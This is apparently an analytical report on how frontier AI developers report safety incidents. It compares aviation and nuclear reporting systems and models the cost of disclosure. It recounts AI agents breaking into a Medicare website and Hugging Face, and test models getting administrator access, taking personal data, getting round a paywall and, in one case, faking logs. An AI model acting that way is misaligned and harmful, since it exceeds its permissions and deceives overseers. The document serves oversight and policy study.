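A non-profit depends on developers' consent to see their evidence. METR could analyse the July attack in detail because OpenAI gave it access. Anthropic has since promised outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company will do the same. These promises are voluntary, so the companies can withdraw them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary critical of the large developers, reports that the FTC plans to demand information from METR as well. If that is right, evidence that a company shares with a non-profit may also reach an enforcer.

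Independent databases also lack contributions from the people who know most. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Wei and Heim contrast it with a US database of dam incidents, which draws on federal programmes, professional organisations and the engineers who work on dams.

Many outsiders will report a problem to a company before they report it to any of these bodies. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a product problem had told a retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to open a channel for reports from affected third parties. Whichever body receives developers' reports will depend on these channels working well.

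### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to receive the reports.

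The system works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe. The form includes an identity strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report, look for urgent hazards and may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It also removes other identifying details from the report.
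4. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, the reporter can produce the strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if certain conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not have shown a lack of competence. The reporter must have filed within ten days and have had no violation on record in the previous five years.
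5. NASA sends alerts about hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of de-identified reports.

The FAA can't use the report itself to punish the reporter, but NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. People therefore have a reason to report even mistakes they think nobody saw, because they can't be sure nobody did and have only ten days to qualify for the protection.

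Wei and Heim write that the system had received more than two million reports by 2023. That averages about 42,000 a year since it began, but recently it has received roughly 100,000 a year. Wei and Heim credit the system with finding hazards that no other source had revealed.

The reports are much less useful for measuring how often something happens. NASA doesn't verify most of them, and two pilots on the same flight may each send one. People who fear a penalty have the strongest reason to file one, so mistakes that break a rule are probably over-represented. If reports of a confusing runway sign double in a year, either more pilots have misread it or more have heard that they should report it, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

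A copy of the aviation reporting system may not work, even with NASA as the neutral recipient. NASA also runs a confidential reporting programme for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies were taking part in 2022, and some had withdrawn because they thought it ineffective. The count may overstate the failure, since it gives a tiny railway the same weight as a national one. An important difference from the aviation system is that railway workers get the programme's protections only if their employer has joined, whereas pilots can report to NASA without their airline's agreement.

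### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry also learned the danger of not sharing warnings between plants. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. They found the fault in time. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody had told the operators there about the incident at Davis-Besse, and they made the same mistake. Part of the reactor core melted. By the end of that year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

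INPO inspects and grades each nuclear plant about every two years, rather than waiting for people to send in reports. Its inspection teams include staff on loan from other companies. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a yearly meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face the others. It also analyses incidents and sends recommendations to every plant, and its inspectors later check whether each one has acted on them. NASA can warn an airline about a hazard but doesn't check whether the airline has acted on the warning.

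The companies also have money at stake in each other's safety. They own the mutual insurer that covers their plants, and it considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law requires every operator to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers.

Peer pressure has not always been enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine operators and close plants, shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's president and chairman left their posts in 1988. Inspections by peers can also miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor. The corrosion had gone on for years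 while both INPO and the commission inspected the plant.

### Which industry frontier AI resembles

If the reporters are companies, frontier AI is much more like nuclear power than aviation. A pilot's report can be hard to trace among 100,000 others, but very few companies could have written a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board during a hacking test. AI companies also share a reputation, as nuclear operators do. In November 2026, Australia published recommendations from its review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. The government announced binding rules for every frontier developer operating in the country on the same day, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

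But frontier AI lacks much of what makes INPO work. In 1979 most electricity companies served their own territories, so a company that helped another run its reactor didn't lose customers to it. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and one could gain business from a rival's accident. They don't insure each other, and no US regulator can close an unsafe AI developer the way the commission closed Peach Bottom. AI companies could copy INPO's private grades and annual meeting more easily than they could reproduce these conditions.

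The aviation model fits better if the reporters are individual employees. Large developers have thousands of them, and some have reason to be afraid to report. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026) describes three researchers who said that OpenAI had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". A public body could take reports from such people and protect them in return. Experience on the railways suggests that this protection shouldn't depend on whether the employer has joined the reporting program.

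Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary systems suit AI, partly because of the competition between developers. They also point out that some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry, and that copying the FAA's close relationship with airlines could lead to regulatory capture of an AI regulator. These doubts seem strongest where the company itself reports. The lack of unions affects employees too, because nobody would bargain for them over what the protection covers.

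### The public bodies that exist now

Like NASA, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but can't fine developers itself. The state's attorney general brings cases for penalties. However, SB 53 allows the office to pass reports to other state agencies, and there is no equivalent of NASA's step of removing identities from reports. Developers gain little from reporting beyond avoiding a penalty for not reporting. The office is used to handling emergencies such as earthquakes and wildfires, so it is probably better placed to alert other agencies than to work out why an AI agent faked its logs. From 2027, it must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents every year.

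New York has put its new office, DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department is used to demanding records and handling confidential information about companies, but developers will probably treat its staff as regulators and write to them through lawyers.

The EU AI Office is the clearest case of a regulator with the power to punish. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and its parent body, the European Commission, can fine developers. OpenAI reported the July attack to the EU, but this is only weak evidence that developers will be open with such a regulator, because the break-in was already public.

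NIST's AI centre, which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is closest to NASA's position. The Vanguard USA notes that the October guidance asks for voluntary reports to this centre and to one at the National Security Agency. The National Security Agency can protect details of a dangerous capability, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to publish lessons for the whole industry. Neither centre can waive penalties as the FAA does, because states, the EU and other federal agencies impose them.

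The NIST centre also lacks stability and perhaps resources. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) relays complaints from industry insiders that the centre lacks the expertise and money to examine the most advanced models. Those insiders may prefer a body of their own, but the director's early departure gives their doubts some support. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for a group where organisations would share lessons from incidents, and for a study of what AI incident reports need to contain. The plans come from a May workshop with more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

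Australia plans to have a new regulator enforce the rules while the Australian AI Safety Institute supplies technical expertise. Companies would have to notify "the Australian Government" of incidents, but it is unclear which body would read the reports first. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement doesn't mention a limited-use rule, which would restrict what officials can do with the information. Without one, developers have no reason to expect the institute to keep their reports from the regulator.

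As more governments choose recipients, a company may have to report the same event several times. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. Wei and Heim describe a simpler arrangement at the US Coast Guard, whose National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency. AI developers could send mandatory reports to a single center of this kind. Confidential reports of near misses would need a separate center, because the people making them need to know that their reports won't be forwarded to an enforcer.

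### The industry's planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan in September 2026 and said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026.

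The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. An industry body that writes the reporting form and certifies the auditors would be an obvious recipient for the reports, although setting the rules doesn't necessarily mean receiving them. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the working group hasn't decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with NIST's centre.

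The companies are modelling their planned authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July, with US government backing. He argued that industry would have to provide most of the money, to attract skilled staff and pay for the computing that large-scale tests need. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the developers also wanted federal oversight, but that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They are now going ahead without that oversight, and nobody has said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

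An AI developer that disliked the new authority's questions could apparently leave and carry on as before, which is a large departure from the FINRA model. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work. INPO is also a private body, but its members know that a regulator will act if INPO can't persuade them.

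CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has its own reasons to object, but the charge has some substance because, under the plan, the three founders would help decide which models count as frontier models and who may audit them. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, according to 李, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

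Altman answers that companies need to coordinate so that competition doesn't push safety aside, and that the industry should report its accidents openly and learn from them quickly. This is a good argument for cooperation, but it doesn't justify letting three companies control the terms. The three companies could meet more of Gomez's objection by giving smaller developers and outsiders seats on the board, and by sharing lessons from incidents with nonmembers.

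Competition law is a related difficulty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow waiver that would let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep rivals out.

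Others object that companies shouldn't police themselves at all. David Robinson, who recently left a senior role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law". Lina Khan, Ferguson's immediate predecessor as FTC chair, made a similar point about the White House accord, calling big tech's self-regulation "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The accord does little to address her objection. Its signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*), but the audit reports go to a committee of each company's own board.

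Supporters can reply that a government body isn't necessarily more independent. Gadinis prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). According to 李, the White House also told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved, so the realistic alternative for now may be no federal body. But the argument for independence from politicians applies equally to independence from the companies that provide the funding.

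The authority would be easier to defend if its founders separated incident reports from their other plans. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the exemptions that worry Ferguson would let companies agree on limits to AI development. Developers can tell each other that an agent got out through a shared internal service without agreeing on how fast to build models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange some findings of this kind.

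## Estimating what disclosure costs a company

A developer that reports a failure suffers harm from the failure itself and any further harm from other people learning of it. Only the further harm is a cost of disclosure. A regulator that wants more reports needs a rough idea of how large it is, because it is the part that legal protections can reduce.

Suppose an agent wipes part of a customer's database. The developer spends $10 million on repairs, announces what happened, then loses $6 million in contracts with other customers and pays lawyers $2 million. The episode cost $18 million, but disclosure cost only $8 million, because the company would have paid for the repairs anyway. If it had kept quiet and a journalist had found out a year later, it might have lost $9 million in contracts and paid a $5 million fine. Compared with that outcome, disclosure saved it $6 million. So disclosure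 can cost or save a company money, depending on whether anyone else would have found out.

### What a company can lose

| Type of cost | What the incident causes | What disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Claims from victims who already know | Claims from victims who wouldn't have known, with the company's own account as evidence |
| Enforcement | Penalties, if officials find out anyway | Investigations that start from the report |
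| Lost customers | Customers the failure harmed | Customers who only read about it |
| Know-how | Usually nothing | Details of tests, safeguards and plans that rivals can use |
| Staff time | Containing and repairing the damage | Drafting, legal review and answering questions |

When a victim hasn't noticed a breach, disclosure can account for nearly all the legal cost, because the victim can't sue over a breach it doesn't know about. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Insurance may not cover the largest claims. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes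 Anthropic's warning to investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Fines are small by comparison, at least under the current rules. Even the EU's maximum, 3% of turnover, would be only about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on revenue of $35 billion for the twelve months to September. The revenue figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. An investigation can cost a company more than the fine, since executives may have to testify and officials may find other problems in the files.

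To be useful to other developers, a report has to explain which test went wrong, how the agent got out and which fix worked. This gives them for free what the reporting company paid to learn. Disclosure can also reveal a company's plans to its rivals. For example, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the weights.

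According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated GPUs (the chips that run AI models). That is more than $15 million over 30 days. Most of this is probably a cost of the incidents rather than of disclosure, because OpenAI would have had to find out what its agents had done before it could correct them, even if it told nobody.

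A company's market value reflects investors' estimate of all these losses together. Adding $1 billion in expected fines to a $5 billion fall in market value would count the fines twice, since the fall already includes investors' estimate of them.

### What a company can gain

The easiest benefit of disclosure to demonstrate is help from others. When OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used in July, JFrog could repair software that OpenAI's own systems relied on. But much of the benefit goes to people outside the disclosing company. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. Australia and Anthropic both learned something from that search, but OpenAI gained little.

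Disclosure can also earn trust, which is valuable to a company that expects more incidents. An official who was told promptly about the last incident has some reason to believe the company when it says it has found nothing else. The value of this trust is hard to estimate because it consists largely of preventing things that would otherwise happen, such as a customer leaving or a regulator ordering an inspection.

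The remaining benefit of disclosing an incident is that the company is treated more leniently than if someone else had exposed it. Share prices provide some evidence on this, though nearly all of it comes from ordinary cyberattacks.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's market value. The researcher uses several months of earlier trading to work out how the share usually moves with the market. The usual model has two numbers: alpha, the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and beta, the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. On the day of the news, the researcher subtracts the return that the model predicts from the actual one:

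$$\text{abnormal return} = \text{actual return} - (\alpha + \beta \times \text{market return})$$

Suppose a developer announces an incident and its share price falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%. If the company's beta is 1.2 and its alpha is close to zero, its expected return that day is −1.2%. The abnormal return is −3% minus −1.2%, or −1.8%. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is an abnormal loss of $36 billion. To measure the reaction over several days, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns to get a cumulative abnormal return.

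The dollar figure depends on how one values the company. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) values Anthropic at about $2 trillion on 19 November, when it became the first frontier AI company to list its shares. But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values it, at the $83 offer price, at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including those it may still have to issue. At these two lower valuations, the same −1.8% is $20 billion or $27 billion.

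This loss falls on shareholders, and it also affects the company when it sells new shares or pays staff with them. At Anthropic, it would also affect the people who decide what to disclose. The Korea Times reports that the chief executive and six other co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. A 1.8% fall would therefore cost them about $2.7 billion. They also hold 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal, so other shareholders couldn't outvote them.

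An event study measures how a company's share price reacts to all the news that arrives during the period studied. When investors learn of an attack from the company's announcement, the fall in price reflects both the damage from the attack and the damage from disclosing it. To separate the two, researchers need similar incidents that became public in different ways.

### What share prices show about cyber incidents

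Recent work on newswire reports of cyber incidents at listed companies found an average abnormal return of about −0.89%, regardless of the type of company or incident. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is a loss of nearly $18 billion in market value, far more than the largest fine Anthropic could face under the EU's AI Act. Applying the percentage directly to AI developers would be rash, because investors' reaction to a break-in at a retailer may be a poor guide to how they would react to a developer losing control of its own product.

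Researchers disagree on whether the kind of company matters. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found stronger negative reactions for companies that people expect to protect their privacy and for those in sectors more vulnerable to attack. AI developers store private conversations from a very large number of users, so based on this finding, investors might punish them more than average if those conversations leaked. The finding is less informative about how investors would react to an agent escaping from a test.

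For a regulator, the most important comparison is between companies that disclosed a cyberattack and companies that outsiders exposed. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) found that companies' shares lost about 0.7% in the month the news came out if they had disclosed the attack themselves, and about 3.6% if they had withheld it and others discovered it.

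Companies choose which attacks to disclose, and the study's results are consistent with managers withholding the more severe ones. Part of the 2.9% gap in lost company value between withheld and disclosed attacks therefore comes from the difference in severity, so the study doesn't show that disclosure saves a company that much. The rest of the gap may be a penalty for concealment, but its size can't be calculated from the two averages.

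<br>

Requiring companies to disclose should reduce this problem, because it leaves managers less choice. Since 18 December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Companies report these incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had done so by February 2025. *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, from the data vendor edgar.tools, listed 71 incidents at 48 companies by June 2026.

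But in the early filings, many companies reported incidents under Item 1.05 that they said had no material impact. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, suggests that the companies may have feared being second-guessed, and notes that the SEC issued guidance about the practice in May 2024. If half of the filings concern incidents that investors don't care about, the average fall in share price will be about half the fall for the other incidents.

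*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) studied these filings by comparing each company's closing price on the day before with its price five trading days after, without subtracting the market's movement. Market movements may partly cancel out over many filings on different dates, but they can easily distort the average of a few dozen. For a single company, the distortion can be large. Mediafax's *Acțiunile Anthropic, dezvoltatorul Claude, au scăzut cu 12% după debutul spectaculos* reports that Anthropic's shares fell 12% on 20 November, their second day of trading, while the Nasdaq fell more than 4%. If Anthropic's beta were 1.2, the market alone would explain nearly 5 points of the fall.

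The number of disclosed incidents also matters. Suppose unrelated events move a typical share's price over the window with a standard deviation of about 3%. The uncertainty in the average is then 3% divided by the square root of the number of incidents. With 26 incidents, it is about 0.6%, so a true average fall of 0.9% would be hard to distinguish from chance. The usual test requires an effect about twice the uncertainty, which would take roughly 44 incidents. Frontier developers with traded shares fall far short of that number.

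### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Most of what follows comes from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day, in Australian time.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient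 records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company found it while reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September, at least 29 days after the discovery, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the message about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in on 19 September.

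Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that it "took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On 6 October Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, but now thought it "better to inform, even with partial information". KBC reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had contacted technical people.

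Ministers thought the break-in did little damage, and most of their criticism of OpenAI's handling concerned the delay in giving notice. This suggests that a company can lose more from late notice than from the incident. But prompt notice might not have spared OpenAI the hearing. Politicians would probably have wanted answers anyway, because the breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and it came to light two months after the Hugging Face attack.

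Part of the delay was also outside OpenAI's immediate control. By Australian dates, the email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident, and it had known about it for at least 29 when the email was sent. Albanese counted all 83 days, as victims naturally do, and the Philadelphia police counted the same way when they complained about Anthropic's false tip. A company that detects incidents slowly may therefore look secretive even if it reports each one the day it finds it.

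Telling the victim privately and telling the public affected OpenAI differently. The private email exposed the company to an investigation, but the headlines began two weeks later. In between, Services Australia's security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without the agency's consent. The agency still had to repair a flawed website and wanted time before the publicity. A regulator can use this difference by requiring immediate private notice and allowing a short, fixed delay before publication.

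OpenAI then changed its practice. KBC reports that, shortly before the October hearing, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Comparing the state's response with the federal government's earlier one would provide only weak evidence about prompt disclosure by a company with a clean record, because OpenAI was already in trouble over Medicare when it told the state.

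### What followed the Hugging Face disclosure

On 21 July, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The California hearing came in August, and the Australian inquiry and announcement of binding rules came in the autumn. The FTC is also investigating several leading developers. By October, according to Information Age, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took actions their users hadn't intended.

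The number of investigations doesn't measure how much the admission harmed OpenAI. Hugging Face had already gone public, so some inquiry was likely whatever OpenAI said. The federal investigation covers other companies too, and a developer can't escape an industry-wide inquiry by not disclosing its own incidents. The admission may also have spared OpenAI something worse, such as Hugging Face naming it first.

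The commercial results are also hard to interpret. Anthropic had break-ins of its own to explain that summer, but its revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, 47% above the previous quarter, according to The Tech Portal. thezvi still describes the period as a rough patch for Anthropic compared with OpenAI and others, and blames the quality of its models at the time, data-retention problems with one of them, and perhaps a seasonal dip in use. By that account, Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI, the company behind the summer's most notorious incident, so customers seem to have cared more about which model worked best than about the incidents.

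Anthropic also found plenty of investors after describing its safety incidents in the prospectus it published on 26 October. Three weeks later it sold 980 million shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. Neither result shows that disclosure cost the companies nothing. Demand for AI was growing quickly and both companies released new models in the same months, so revenue could rise 47% and still be lower than it would have been without the incidents. Many business customers sign contracts that they can't cancel within a quarter, so any who decided to leave may not show up in the figures until 2027.

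### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to its business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Several of these risks directly concern the cost of incidents.

The filing warns that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic had just suspended some tests and paused its riskier training environments after four of its models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had internet access because an outside testing partner had left the connection on. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model was working on an impossible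 task when it found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings there and obtained someone's personal data. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape oversight. Hindustan Times describes these incidents as previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had published an account in July of break-ins during misconfigured tests.

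When a company pauses a product after an incident, the lost revenue is a cost of the incident if the company would have paused anyway. If it paused only because customers or officials had heard about the incident, the loss is a cost of disclosure. An outsider usually can't tell why the company paused.

Anthropic also told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage" to the industry. If so, part of the cost of a disclosure falls on competitors, who have no say in it. This gives developers a reason to help each other avoid accidents, but also to prefer that a rival's accident stay private. An event study that compares the disclosing company's shares with other AI shares would miss the damage to the industry, because it would treat a fall in both as an ordinary market movement and subtract it. A comparison with a broad index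 that contains less AI would give a better estimate.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic also warned in an earlier draft of the filing that it may discover some capabilities only after it has released a model and serious incidents have followed. A company in that position can't estimate its future disclosure costs well because it doesn't know what it will have to disclose.

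None of these passages gives a probability or an amount, and reading them as forecasts would be a mistake. Companies write risk sections partly to protect themselves, since a shareholder who was warned of a danger will find it harder to sue over it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, who notes that long lists of risks are common in these filings. thezvi, by contrast, complains that Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The factual parts of the filing, such as the length of the training delay, are better evidence than the warnings.

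### Estimating the cost without a share price

OpenAI still has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic had none until 19 November, so neither had a share price that could respond to the incidents of that summer. Google, Microsoft and Meta are listed, but they are large businesses with many concerns besides AI safety incidents. The share prices of a developer's investors don't help much either. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic. If Anthropic lost 1.8% of its value, a $100 billion stake would lose $1.8 billion. For an investor worth $2 trillion, that is 0.09%, which would be too small to distinguish from the share's ordinary daily movements.

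Anthropic's listing will make its disclosure costs easier to estimate, but a researcher who wants 120 trading days of history to estimate its beta will have to wait until about May 2027. Even then, the effect of a single disclosure will be hard to isolate, because developers often disclose several things at once. On 18 September, Australian officials were discussing news that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas. Anthropic announced on 25 October that its Claude model had got round a paywall to reach voter statistics from the state of Georgia, and published its prospectus the next day. Had its shares been trading, the price would have responded to the Georgia incident, the prospectus's 93 pages of risks and the company's finances within two days of each other.

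The SEC's four-day rule may not produce the right data either, because it covers incidents that threaten the reporting company's own systems or information. When an agent breaks into someone else's website, the company that built the agent may have nothing to report under Item 1.05, even if investors would want to know. An incident in early July, when OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's internal services, is closer to what the rule covers.

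For now, a regulator could learn more by asking companies directly. Six months after each disclosure, it could ask for the legal fees, the staff hours spent on the report, any claims from people who first learned of the incident from the report, and any contracts that customers cancelled citing the incident. It should ask separately about the cost of repairs, which the company would have paid even without disclosure. Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate, so the regulator would need to check a sample of the answers against invoices and cancellation letters. The answers would still leave out sales lost to potential customers who never signed.

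## Working out when a developer will disclose

A company that discovers an incident can compare the cost of disclosing it with the expected cost of keeping quiet. Let D be the extra cost of disclosure, after subtracting benefits such as help from others. If the company conceals the incident and somebody else exposes it, the company loses L in customers, lawsuits and reputation, and pays a penalty F for the concealment. Let q be the chance of exposure. The company pays for repairs either way, so they drop out, and disclosure is cheaper when

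$$D < q(L + F), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{D}{L + F}$$

Suppose disclosure would cost a developer $50 million, and exposure would cost the same plus a $100 million penalty for concealment. Disclosure is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is above 50/150, or 33%. The table shows how different policies change that threshold.

| Policy | Amounts in $ million | Disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above |
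|---|---|---|
| Starting point | D = 50, L = 50, F = 100 | 33% |
| Protect companies that disclose | D falls to 25 | 17% |
| Protect companies whether or not they disclose | D and L both fall to 25 | 20% |
| Double the penalty | F rises to 200 | 20% |
| California's maximum fine | F = 1 | 98% |
| The EU's maximum fine, for a company of Anthropic's size | F = about 1,000 | About 5% |
| No penalty | F = 0 | 100%, so it never pays |

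In this example, halving the cost of disclosure has the same effect as raising the penalty from $100 million to $250 million. But the protection has to be limited to companies that disclose. If a government limits liability for every company that has an incident, it also makes concealment cheaper, and if there is no penalty for concealment, halving both D and L doesn't change whether a company will disclose.

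F is the penalty a company expects to pay, which may be far below the legal maximum. It is zero when no law requires the company to report the event, which California officials said was the case for the attack on Hugging Face.

Better detection raises q, the probability of exposure, without changing the threshold, so more companies end up above it. Exposure is currently unlikely for many incidents because most information about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this point when it argues for protecting whistleblowers, who can also expose incidents.

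A model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) shows why a reporting law can have little effect. It multiplies the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form by the enforcement cost that follows. If that cost is $40 million, a law that gets 90% of incidents reported adds $36 million to the expected cost of an incident, which gives the company a good reason to prevent it, while a law that gets 5% reported adds only $2 million. The model treats the share of incidents reported as fixed, but companies partly choose it. Enforcement that follows a report is part of the cost of disclosing (D), so a regulator that punishes reported incidents more harshly may receive fewer reports. It can avoid this by punishing concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

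The rule is better for comparing policies than for predicting what one company will do. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in even though an OpenAI executive later agreed that it might not have been discovered otherwise. With a 10% chance of exposure and the amounts above, concealment would have had an expected cost of $15 million, compared with $50 million for disclosure. OpenAI may have thought exposure was more likely than that, or expected far worse treatment if officials caught it hiding something after the Hugging Face attack. Its staff may also have thought that Australia should know. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they don't see a company's estimates.

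### When outsiders should treat silence as bad news

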